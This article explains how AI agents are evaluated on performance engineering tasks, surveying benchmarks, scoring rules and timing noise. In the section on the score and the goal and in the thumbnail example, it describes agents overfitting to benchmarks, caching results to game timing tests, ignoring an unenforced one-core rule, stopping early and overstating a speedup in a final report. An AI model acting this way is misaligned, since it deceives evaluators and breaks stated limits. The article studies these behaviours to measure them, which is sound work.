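# Performance engineering tasks as a test of AI agents' capability and honesty

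## What is a performance engineering task, and why give one to an AI agent?

Performance engineering means making a working program run faster without changing what it computes. Companies pay people to do it because a program that finishes in half the time needs about half the machines. To test an AI agent on this work, evaluators give it a slow program (the base program), a set of correctness tests and a clock. The agent must reduce the program's running time while still passing the tests. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results over many steps, using tools, memory and a budget provided by the software around it (the harness).

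Many of the programs are kernels, which are small programs that each run one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator. They are unrelated to operating system kernels. Other tasks involve software libraries, compilers (which translate source code into machine instructions) or renderers (which compute a picture from a scene description). Evaluators can check all these programs in much the same way, by comparing their output before and after the change.

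### What performance engineers do

Performance engineers work in a loop. They run the program under a profiler, a tool that records how much time each part of the code takes, and look for the bottleneck, the part that most limits the program's speed. They change that code, check that the output is still right and time the program again. Then they go back to the profiler, because the bottleneck is usually now in a different part of the code.

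*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), the opening lecture of an MIT course, takes one small program through this loop. The program multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which requires about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Written as three nested loops in Python, it took almost six hours to run on a server with 18 processor cores.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
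|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5× |
| Compiler's optimization switched on | 55 | 3.3× |
| Outer loop in parallel on all cores | 3.0 | 18× |
| Matrices cut into tiles | 1.8 | 1.7× |
| Matrices divided recursively | 1.3 | 1.4× |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× |
| Vector instructions by hand, with other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8× |

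All the versions do essentially the same amount of arithmetic, and the gains come from arranging it to suit the machine. A processor fetches memory in blocks and keeps recent blocks in a cache, a small, fast store nearby. The first C version jumps through one of the matrices 4,096 numbers at a time, so most of each block goes unused. The reordered version swaps two loops so that the program reads neighboring numbers, which cut the share of accesses that missed the cache from 7.7% to 1.0%. Tiling also makes better use of the cache, because the program finishes with one patch of the matrices while it is still there. Parallel execution uses all the cores, and vector instructions let each core operate on several numbers at once.

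Another common optimization, not shown in the table, is a better algorithm, meaning a method that reaches the same answer in fewer steps. For example, finding a name in a sorted list of a million entries can take a million comparisons if the program checks every entry in order, but only about twenty if it repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search.

Engineers learn much of this only by trying. Leiserson tested six tile sizes, and the times ranged from 1.7 to 6.7 seconds. Running the innermost loop in parallel instead of the outermost took 532 seconds, about ten times as long as using a single core. Leiserson also warns in the lecture that few programs have as much room for improvement as this one.

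### Arithmetic and memory

Most programs are limited by how many arithmetic operations a chip can do per second and how many bytes it can move per second between its memory and its arithmetic units (the memory bandwidth). *All About Rooflines*, an online guide, explains how to estimate running time from these limits. Dividing the program's operations by the chip's arithmetic speed gives the arithmetic time, and dividing the bytes it must move by the bandwidth gives the transfer time. Even if the chip does both at once, the program takes at least as long as the longer of the two.

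The transfer time is often much longer than the arithmetic time. According to Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022), an A100, a GPU common in AI work, can perform 19.5 trillion general arithmetic operations per second and move 1.5 trillion bytes per second to or from memory. Suppose a kernel doubles a billion four-byte numbers. The arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, while reading the numbers and writing them back takes about 5 milliseconds. The kernel is memory-bound, so a chip with faster arithmetic would not run it much faster.

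A program that spends most of its time moving data will run faster if it moves less. If it takes the cosine of every number in a list and then the cosine of each result, two separate kernels each read and write the whole list. A single kernel that does both steps reads and writes the list only once, so it takes about half the time. Engineers call this fusion. Besides computation and data movement, Horace He lists overhead as a third use of time, which includes running the Python interpreter and launching kernels. Which optimizations are worth trying depends on which of the three takes the most time, and a wrong diagnosis can waste days.

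### Speedup and Amdahl's law

Speedup is the running time of the base program divided by the running time of the changed program. A speedup of 2 means the changed program takes half as long, and a speedup below 1 means the change made it slower.

A speedup figure means little unless the reader knows which program it is measured against. Leiserson's last version is 53,292 times as fast as the Python loops, but only 1.05 times as fast as Intel's professional mathematics library, which took 0.41 seconds. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) likewise notes that compilers already speed up GPU code automatically, so a kernel written by a language model has value only if it is faster than what the compiler produces.

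Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, relates the speedup of a part to the speedup of the whole. If a part takes a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 60 of them in one function. Making that function 10 times faster cuts its time to 6 seconds. With the other 40 seconds unchanged, the program now takes 46 seconds, an overall speedup of 100/46, or about 2.2. The unchanged code has gone from 40% of the running time to 87%, which is why engineers profile again after every successful optimization. Even if the function took no time at all, the program would still take 40 seconds, a speedup of 2.5.

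In one real case, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel in the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time, but at Gemini's scale a 1% cut still saves a lot of computing.

### Why evaluators use these tasks

A bug fix usually passes or fails, but a speedup can be 1.1x, 1.5x or 40x, so it can separate agents that would all get the same mark on a pass-or-fail test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists this among the advantages of an optimization measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Finer scores also make it possible to compare costs. METR (2026) estimated from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, that each further 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500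 in human labor.

Checking the work is also easy, because no person has to read the code. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) run the original program and the model's version on random inputs, compare the outputs and time both repeatedly. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *GSO* that a performance test specifies the task more precisely than the bug reports behind many other coding benchmarks, which can be ambiguous.

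Usually nobody knows the best possible result. The hardware limits how fast a program can run, but even the best programs may fall well short of that limit. Leiserson's final version and Intel's library both reach only about 40% of the server's peak arithmetic speed. An agent can therefore beat the human expert, and the task can still measure improvement beyond that point. Having room to beat the expert also helps address the worry that a model has seen a benchmark's answers in training. A model might have memorized an expert's optimization from a public code repository, but Shetty and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely when the model's version is much faster than the expert's.

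Performance engineering also affects AI development itself. Training and running large models takes enormous amounts of computing, and good kernels have been slow to arrive. Ouyang and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, came five years after that design, which today's language models use. Moving it to a newer generation of Nvidia chips took two years from the chips' release. An agent that does such work well lets its developer do more research for the same money. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This is one reason why people who worry about AI speeding up its own development monitor progress in optimization. In a 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that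 capabilities that could accelerate AI research are also getting harder to measure.

AI companies already test people this way. Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimization team, built a hiring test in which candidates speed up a program on a simulated accelerator. More than 1,000 people have taken it. Hume writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that successive Claude models did so well on the test that the company had to redesign it repeatedly.

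### The score and the goal

The evaluator wants a better program, but the agent's score depends on how fast the program runs and whether it passes a set of tests. That score can rise without any improvement that a user would notice.

Sometimes this happens with no sign that the agent intended to cheat. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent could run a public benchmark suite as it worked, and the engine became heavily overfit to that suite. It was fast on the benchmark's searches but much less impressive elsewhere. The agent made its optimizations more general only after Luu warned it of a second benchmark with held-out inputs, test data that an agent never sees while it works. Performance on the held-out benchmark then became acceptable, so the agent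 was capable of writing more general code.

Even when the work is honest, the choice of inputs can make an improvement look larger than it is. Luu later had an agent add the engine to ripgrep, a widely used search tool. A few very simple long-running queries became two to four times faster, but the gain was about 7% on representative held-out queries where the new method was meant to apply.

Other cases look more like shortcuts. Shetty and colleagues saw agents tweak compiler settings or add a fast path for particular inputs, which they call lazy optimizations. They also show how an average can mislead. If a program becomes 1,000 times faster on one test and 10 times slower on another, the geometric mean speedup is 10, even though half the tests got worse. Correctness tests can also be flawed, and *KernelBench-Verified* notes that several groups have independently found weaknesses in KernelBench's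 tests.

A performance engineering task can test honesty because the measured speed rewards something slightly different from what the instructions describe. The agent works for hours under this mismatch, then usually writes a summary that the evaluator can compare with what it did.

### Four behaviors in one example

Suppose a photo website has a program that makes thumbnails in three sizes from every photo. The program takes 10 seconds to process a test batch of 200 photos, 3 to decode the files and 7 to shrink the photos. An AI agent has eight hours to make the program as fast as possible for any photo a user might upload. The program must use only one processor core, because the website needs the others. The tests compare the thumbnails with correct ones but don't check how many cores the program uses.

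The agent rewrites the shrinking code with vector instructions, which cuts that step from 7 seconds to 1 and the whole batch from 10 seconds to 4, a real speedup of 2.5 times. Decoding now takes three quarters of the time, because the program decodes each photo three times, once for every thumbnail size. Decoding each photo once would bring the total down to 2 seconds. But the agent concludes, without measuring, that the disk cannot deliver the files any faster, and it stops after an hour. **Search depth** is how far an agent pursues real improvements before it gives up. Hume saw Claude Opus 4.5 also stop early on the hiring test, after concluding that memory bandwidth left no room for improvement. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way around the limit.

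Next the agent spreads the work over four cores. The program now finishes in 1 second and passes every test. This would be a good optimization on another task, but here it breaks a rule. **Respect for constraints** means following the instructions even where no test enforces them.

The agent then notices that the timing script always uses the same 200 photos. It saves the finished thumbnails to disk, so later runs only have to copy them. The batch now takes 0.05 seconds, a speedup of 200, but the saved thumbnails don't help with new photos that users upload. Raising the score without doing the intended optimization is **test exploitation**, which the literature also calls reward hacking.

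In its final message, the agent claims a 200-fold speedup from vector instructions. **Honest reporting** would have meant giving the speedup as 2.5-fold on new photos with one core, disclosing the extra cores and the saved thumbnails, and admitting that the limit on decoding was a guess. An agent can do well on one of these behaviors and badly on another. If the agent had saved the thumbnails and said so, it would still have exploited the test, but the evaluator would have known to throw out the result.

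## Which benchmarks exist, and how do they turn speed into a score?

The main performance benchmarks for AI agents date from 2025 and 2026. Their tasks range from rewriting a single kernel, which a model can do in one reply, to finding the slow code in a whole software project. Depending on the benchmark, the score compares the running time of the agent's code with that of the original program, that of a human expert's code, or the hardware bound, which is the shortest time the chip's arithmetic and memory speeds allow. The same patch can therefore score well under one rule and get nothing under another.

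### Single kernels

KernelBench has 250 tasks in PyTorch, a Python library for building AI models. Ouyang and colleagues sorted them into 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete models, such as the image classifier AlexNet (Level 3).

A typical Level 2 task has three steps: a convolution, which slides a small filter over an image, adding a constant to each result, and replacing negative numbers with zero. The model receives PyTorch code for these steps. It also receives the size and number format of the inputs, because the best kernel depends on both. It must return code that does the same job, but it can use any programming language and choose which operations to replace. The obvious optimization here is to fuse the three steps into one kernel.

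The evaluation program compares the two versions on five sets of random inputs and times both repeatedly. There is no expert solution to match, so the new version only has to beat PyTorch. Beating PyTorch is hard at Level 1 because it often calls kernels that specialists have tuned.

The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks in which the new version is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch:

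$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

*N* is the number of tasks, and the term inside the sum is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for four of five tasks, with speedups of 0.6, 1.1, 1.4 and 3. Its fast_0, which counts every correct kernel, is 80%, its fast_1 is 60% and its fast_2 is 20%. Most reports give fast_1, which counts a speedup of 1.01 the same as a speedup of 50.

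In the basic setup, the model replies once and never runs its code. Ouyang and colleagues also let models revise their kernels over several rounds, using error messages, test results and profiler output. With this feedback, the best fast_1 at Level 2 rose from 36% to 72%.

Many of the original KernelBench tasks were too small to time well. Dozens finished within microseconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, so the time to launch the kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, resized the Level 1 and 2 tasks to take roughly 1 to 15 milliseconds. For example, the task of replacing negative numbers with zero went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The revision also repaired tasks whose steps canceled out, including one whose output was always a list of ones.

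The score also depends on the PyTorch settings used for the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, in a mode called TF32 that a programmer switches on with one line of code. The original benchmark leaves it off, so a generated kernel can look fast merely by using it. *KernelBench-Verified*, by researchers at Meta and Stanford, switches TF32 on for the baseline as well, which made PyTorch more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the problems. It also tests each kernel on larger, smaller and negative inputs. The average speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 1.43 under the original rules and 0.88 under the new ones, so its correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, as were those of the other six models tested.

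That study also measured peak memory use, which fast_p does not measure. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more GPU memory than PyTorch. A kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may be unusable in a real system.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on a software baseline alone. The Nvidia team used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models, then selected 235 as tasks for Nvidia's B200 GPU. Of these, 81 are attention tasks, based on the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. In such a task the agent receives a specification, a PyTorch version and often around 16 workloads of different sizes. The number of texts processed together typically ranges from 1 to 64 and their length from 128 to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), so a kernel that is fast at only one size will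 not do well.

The agent's output must match that of the PyTorch reference within a tolerance that Lin and colleagues set by running the reference repeatedly. When timing kernels, the harness fixes the GPU's clock speed and clears its cache. The team calculates each task's hardware bound from its arithmetic time and transfer time. The SOL ("speed of light") score compares the agent's kernel with a baseline kernel and that bound. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1.

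Unlike plain speedup, the SOL score indicates how much room is left for improvement. A threefold speedup could be close to the best possible result or far below it. Lin and colleagues ran their own optimizing agent on all 235 tasks and got a median score of 0.732.

### Whole software projects

Three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, build their tasks from past changes that made open-source projects faster. The agent gets the code as it stood just before the change. The human's change, called the reference patch, shows how much improvement was possible.

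Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited all three. The main differences are in what the agent is given and which programs the evaluators time:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 102 tasks, 10 projects | 140 tasks, 9 projects | 498 tasks, 9 projects |
| What the agent receives | Code, build script, one performance test | Code, functions to speed up | Code, one slow workload |
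| Correctness check | Output checks in the performance tests | The project's unit tests | The project's unit tests |
| What evaluators time | Performance tests from a language model | The same unit tests | Workload scripts by human annotators |

Unit tests are short programs that developers keep with a project to check that its parts still work.

GSO includes llama.cpp, software for running language models. In one performance test, llama.cpp runs a Qwen model to generate replies to prompts from a public collection of conversations. The agent sees one test like this and has three hours to make the code faster. In their prompt, Shetty and colleagues instruct the agent to keep the software functionally equivalent and to make general improvements instead of tuning for the test's specific inputs. Evaluators then run all the performance tests for that task, including ones the agent has not seen.

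GSO's score depends on how close the agent gets to the expert. For each test *i*, Shetty and colleagues divide the running time of the expert's version by that of the agent's version, which gives a speedup *s_i*. They combine the *n* tests with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}$$

The harmonic mean is the overall speedup if every test takes equally long with the expert's code, so a test that gets much slower sharply lowers the result. For the earlier speedups of 1,000 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.2, while the geometric mean is 10.

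The agent solves the task if its patch passes the correctness checks and *S* is at least 0.95. Opt@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. More generally, Opt@*K* is the share in which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds:

$$\text{Opt}_{p}@K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{some attempt } k \le K \text{ is correct and has } S \ge p\right)$$

Shetty and colleagues use *p* = 0.95 by default. Lowering *p* shows how much of the difficulty lies in speed. At the benchmark's launch, Claude 4.0 succeeded on 70% of tasks with *p* = 0, where any correct patch counts, but on fewer than 5% with the default *p*.

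SWE-Perf gives the agent more help by naming the functions to optimize. It times the code with existing unit tests, which usually run quickly. Evaluators run each test 20 times, discard outliers and use a statistical test to find how large a gain the measurements support. A reference patch had to show a gain above 5% to enter the benchmark, but many made almost no difference to speed when Chen and colleagues reran them on other machines.

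*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses separate workload scripts written for the benchmark. The agent has to find the cause of the slowness and work out which unit tests cover the code it changes. This setup is more realistic than giving the agent a list of functions, because performance engineers often start with this little information. The agent gets three hours, up to 100 actions and one submission.

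The score for each task is the *speedup ratio*, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\text{speedup}_{\text{agent}}}{\text{speedup}_{\text{expert}}}$$

If the expert made the program 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that fails the unit tests counts as leaving the program at its original speed, so here it scores 1/5, or 0.2. Oddly, a correct patch that halves the program's speed scores 0.1, less than a broken patch.

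Ma and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the ratios over all 498 tasks, with a minimum of 0.001 for each. A few very poor results can therefore outweigh many good ones. For example, if an agent equals the expert on nine tasks but has a ratio of 0.01 on a tenth, the harmonic mean is 0.09, while the ordinary average would be 0.90.

To compare the rules, suppose a program takes 10 seconds and an expert cuts that to 2. Three agents produce correct versions that take 8, 2.2 and 0.5 seconds.

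| Agent's time | Speedup over base program | Counts toward fast_1 | Solved under GSO's rule | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 1.25× | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| 2.2 s | 4.5× | Yes | No | 0.91 |
| 0.5 s | 20× | Yes | Yes | 4.0 |

All three count equally toward fast_1. GSO's rule gives no credit for the 2.2-second result, even though that agent achieved most of the expert's improvement. Only the speedup ratio gives each of the three a different score. Ma and colleagues chose it partly so that the benchmark would still distinguish between models once they outperform the experts.

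Testing only one workload per task can also miss a patch that speeds up that workload but slows down other uses of the software. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) address this in FormulaCode, a benchmark of 957 bottlenecks from scientific Python projects. Its tasks have about 265 performance workloads each on average, which the projects' communities maintain.

### AI serving software

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) takes 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models for many users at once. The agent receives the code as it was just before a human optimized it, with a description of the bottleneck that leaves out the solution, and has two hours to work.

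Evaluators run the benchmark commands from the original human change on H100 GPUs. They measure either the time to first token, which is how long a user waits for a reply to begin, or throughput, which is how much work the server completes per second. For waiting time, the comparison with the expert is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{expert's time} - \text{agent's time}}{\text{expert's time}} \times 100$$

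A result above 5% beats the expert, and anything from −5% to 5% counts as similar. If the expert's version starts to reply after 200 milliseconds, the agent's version needs to start within 210 milliseconds to count as similar or better.

An agent can speed up code without making the intended optimization, so Nangia and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare each patch with the expert's and judge whether it targeted the same bottleneck. When a patch matched or beat the expert's speed, they also checked that the served model had not lost accuracy on standard evaluation questions.

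The tested agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex CLI with GPT-5, and TRAE, an open-source harness from ByteDance, with each model. In the table, "fast" means matching or beating the expert under the 5% rule, and "slow" includes patches that crashed the benchmark.

| Software and agent | Right target, fast | Right target, slow | Wrong target, fast | Wrong target, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
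| vLLM: Claude Code | 18 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| vLLM: Codex CLI | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| vLLM: TRAE with Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| vLLM: TRAE with GPT-5 | 7 | 27 | 1 | 4 |
| SGLang: Claude Code | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| SGLang: Codex CLI | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SGLang: TRAE with Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SGLang: TRAE with GPT-5 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agents targeted the right bottleneck in 183 of 216 attempts, but 98 of those 183 patches fell short of the expert's speed. The gap was widest for TRAE with GPT-5 on vLLM, where it found the right target in 34 of 39 tasks but succeeded in only 7. Nangia and colleagues conclude that these agents often understand the problem but fail to carry out the fix.

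The task description told the agents which bottleneck to address, which weakens the evidence that they understood the problem well. When Ma and colleagues gave agents only a slow workload, the agents often struggled to find the places that experts had improved. A result marked as slow in the table may also be a real improvement that was more than 5% behind the expert's.

There is better evidence that carrying out the fix is hard. Shetty and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini written plans for GSO tasks, based on the expert's patch, that included which files to change and how. It still solved only 5.7% of tasks in one attempt. With ten attempts per task, it solved 21% of the Python-only tasks but only 4% of those involving lower-level languages such as C.

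The results also depend on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 46% of the vLLM tasks in Claude Code and 28% in TRAE, but on 27% of the SGLang tasks in Claude Code and 80% in TRAE. These differences nearly cancel out over all 54 tasks, where the four agents each succeeded on 20 to 23.

### The full loop of profiling and editing

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test a performance engineer's whole loop, from the first profile to the final timing. Its 12 tasks involve programs such as an image processor, a climate model and a database query engine. Each program works correctly but is deliberately slow, for example because it accesses memory in a wasteful order or leaves vector instructions unused.

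The agent receives the code and a text file describing the goal, but it cannot see the reference solution, the evaluation program or the held-out inputs. The score is the *verified speedup*, which counts only if the new program passes hidden correctness tests. Experts also review suspicious results, because some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts tailored to the evaluation procedure.

Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness, and none was best on more than 4 of the 12 tasks. GLM-5.1 had the highest geometric mean speedup, 9.9, without being the fastest on any task. That mean covers only the 10 tasks on which the model had a valid result, so it is not directly comparable with the other means.

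The harness again made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 made the text processor 23.5 times faster with a harness called OpenCode, but only 4% faster with Claude Code. On the image processor, Claude Code did better, with a speedup of 10.7 against OpenCode's 4.3. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be luck.

A ninefold average speedup on PERFOPT-Bench is not comparable to a ratio of 0.2 on SWE-fficiency, which measures the agent's speedup against an expert's. PERFOPT-Bench uses deliberately slow programs, and its score does not involve an expert's time. An agent could therefore make one of these programs nine times faster and still be well behind a good engineer.

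One task in FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long software tasks, starts from code that is already fast. The agent has to speed up one layer of IBM's Granite-Mamba-2 model. Prime Intellect, which helped design the task, chose a model that engineers had already optimized with specialized kernels, so that the agent would need to find new improvements instead of easy ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the benchmark's current version has 34 tasks, only some of them in performance engineering. Agents get up to 20 hours per task, and the main score is the average over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

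### Compilers and renderers

None of these benchmarks is devoted to compilers or renderers, but some tasks come close. In a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic lists a "Kernels task" and a "Novel compiler" task among its internal AI research evaluations. An Anthropic researcher has also tested each generation of Claude 4 models on a larger project, in which the agent had to write from scratch an optimizing C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a functional compiler. The project mainly tests whether an agent can build a compiler, rather than whether it can make an existing one faster.

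In some PERFOPT-Bench tasks, the agent can gain speed by changing how the code is compiled, such as by using different compiler settings, instructions for a specific processor, or switches that turn on faster versions of the code. The `build_perf` task, which seems from its name to be one of these, left little room for improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 achieved speedups of only 1.1x to 1.3x, depending on the harness.

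*LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels* (2025) is a small study of Gaussian splatting, which draws a three-dimensional scene as many soft, colored blobs. Researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini and Claude to speed up the kernels of three renderers. After a single request, most of the models made the original renderer faster, by up to 24%. The other two renderers, Seele and TC-GS, already had hand-tuned kernels, and the models' changes broke the code. After the researchers fixed the errors by hand, GPT-5's version of Seele was 6% faster, but the unrepaired version would have earned no credit on a benchmark that requires correct output.

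GSO also has tasks from Pillow, a Python library for editing images. In some of them, the agent speeds up the handling of animated GIFs. This is image processing rather than rendering in the strict sense, but evaluators can check it the same way, by comparing the pictures the code produces before and after the change.

### Scores at launch and in 2026

The table compares the best results in the papers that introduced three of the benchmarks with the latest results available.

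| Benchmark and measure | Best in original paper | Latest best |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench Level 1, fast_1 | 12% (DeepSeek R1) | 52% (GPT-5.5) |
| KernelBench Level 2, fast_1 | 36% (DeepSeek R1) | 65% (GPT-5.5) |
| KernelBench Level 3, fast_1 | 12% (OpenAI o1) | 38% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GSO, Opt@1 | Under 5% (Claude 4.0) | 44% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| SWE-fficiency, speedup ratio | 0.225 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.348 (MiniMax M3) |

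The KernelBench columns are not directly comparable. The original figures allow one attempt per task and use PyTorch without TF32 as the baseline. The newer figures, from *KernelBench-Verified*, take the best of five attempts, which helps the model, but they use a faster baseline, PyTorch with TF32, and stricter tests. Correctness is now a much smaller obstacle. GPT-5.5 produced a correct kernel for at least 96% of the tasks at every level, whereas for most models in early 2025, more than half of the kernels failed.

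Scores on GSO have risen quickly. In a winter update, GSO (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 42% and GPT-5.5 40%, according to the task-by-task results that Shetty and colleagues released. These figures count any patch that met the speed target and passed the tests. The GSO leaderboard now also has a "hack-adjusted" score, which penalizes patches that a detector flags for tricks such as reusing stored results.

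The SWE-fficiency paper covers fairly recent models, so its score is less dated. Ma and colleagues found that skill at fixing bugs did not carry over well to making code faster. GPT-5 mini solved 62.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used bug-fixing benchmark, but its speedup ratio on SWE-fficiency was below 0.04. The newer score of 0.348 comes from LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, last updated in June 2026. SWE-Perf has fewer published results. LLM Stats' *SWE-Perf* page lists only one, a score of 0.031 for MiniMax M2.1, which corresponds to a gain of about 3%.

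Chen and colleagues found that rankings can change with the scoring rule and that some reference speedups disappear on other machines, so small differences between models on these leaderboards may mean little.

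## How much of a measured speedup is noise or an effect of the scoring rule?

A measured speedup can be misleading even when the agent hasn't cheated. Timing noise is rarely a serious problem when a patch halves a program's running time, but a gain of a few percent can vanish on another machine, as some of the experts' speedups in published benchmarks do. The scoring rule can distort a result even more. On SWE-fficiency, the same patches from one agent look either equal to the experts' work or only 16% as good, depending on how the evaluator averages the results.

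### Why running times vary

A program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. The operating system may interrupt it to run other programs, and programs running at the same time compete with it for memory bandwidth. A second run may finish sooner because its data is already in the cache. Processors also change their clock speed, for example by slowing down when they get hot.

Differences between processor models are more lasting. Tiles that fit in one chip's cache may be too big for another's, so a patch can speed up a program a lot on one machine and only a little on another. Shetty and colleagues timed agents' GSO patches on machines with 16, 32 and 64 cores and got quite different speedups over the base program. They report that the Opt@K score was unaffected, because it compares the agent's patch with the expert's on the same machine. This comparison cancels effects that are equal for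 both patches, but not differences in how well each suits the processor.

Evaluators can remove some of the variation. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues give each running task its own processor cores and nearby memory, and run the software that manages the tests on separate cores. They timed the same patches three times for each of three agents, and each agent's overall score changed by less than 1%. Because the patches and the type of machine stayed the same, this result doesn't show how much scores would vary on other processors or if the agents attempted the tasks again.

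### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Averaging many runs reduces random error, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, found that the standard deviation of its timings averaged about 11% of the running time. If the errors are independent, the average of 20 runs has a typical error of 11%/√20, or about 2.5%. The difference between two such averages has a typical error of about 3.5%, so a true gain of 5% would not stand out clearly from the noise.

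A significance test estimates how often noise alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. SWE-Perf uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the timings of both versions together and checks whether the new version's times tend to be shorter. To find how large a gain the data support, the evaluation program reduces the original version's times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, until the new version is no longer significantly faster. Suppose the original takes about 100 milliseconds and the new version about 90. If the new version is still significantly faster when the original's times are cut by 6% but not by 7%, SWE-Perf credits the patch with a 6% gain, not 10%.

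Repeating a benchmark doesn't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. If one version always starts with its data in the cache, a thousand runs will produce a precise but wrong estimate of the speedup. Twenty runs on one processor also can't show that a patch is faster on a different one.

Selecting the best results can create false gains too. If an evaluator tests 1,000 useless patches and accepts any result that noise would produce less than 10% of the time, about 100 will pass. An agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest can mistake noise for a speedup in the same way, as happens on the NanoGPT speedrun. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-evaluation that timed programs from four benchmarks again over 30 runs. Only 6.11% of the programs labeled as performant were significantly faster than the standard versions.

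Newer benchmarks try to protect more against noise. HPCAgent-Bench counts a speedup as 1 (no change) unless a significance test supports the difference. *SWE-Opt* (2026) accepts only effects above a noise threshold, which it sets from the variation within and between containers (isolated copies of the software environment).

### Replaying the experts' patches on other machines

In their July 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues tested whether the experts' speedups in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency hold on different hardware. They ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. Two types had Intel processors and two had AMD, from generations Google Cloud introduced between 2019 and 2025. All had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory.

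Chen and colleagues then applied the rule that each benchmark had originally used to accept its tasks:

- GSO's rule is that every selected performance test must run at least 1.2 times as fast with the expert's patch, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests.
- SWE-Perf's rule is that the significance test must support a gain of more than 5%.
- SWE-fficiency's rule is that the average time saved must be more than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running times.

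| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Completed every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the base program in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the original rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median standard deviation across replays (percentage points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Six tasks did not complete every replay, for reasons such as missing data, missing software or some machines lacking a required processor instruction.

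The audit's count of 39 valid tasks understates GSO's reliability. The expert's patch beat the base program in every replay on 91 tasks, usually by a wide margin. But a task fails the audit if even one performance test falls below the required speedup in any of the 12 replays. A task with a 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time, if the replays were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their strict standard may exclude usable tasks.

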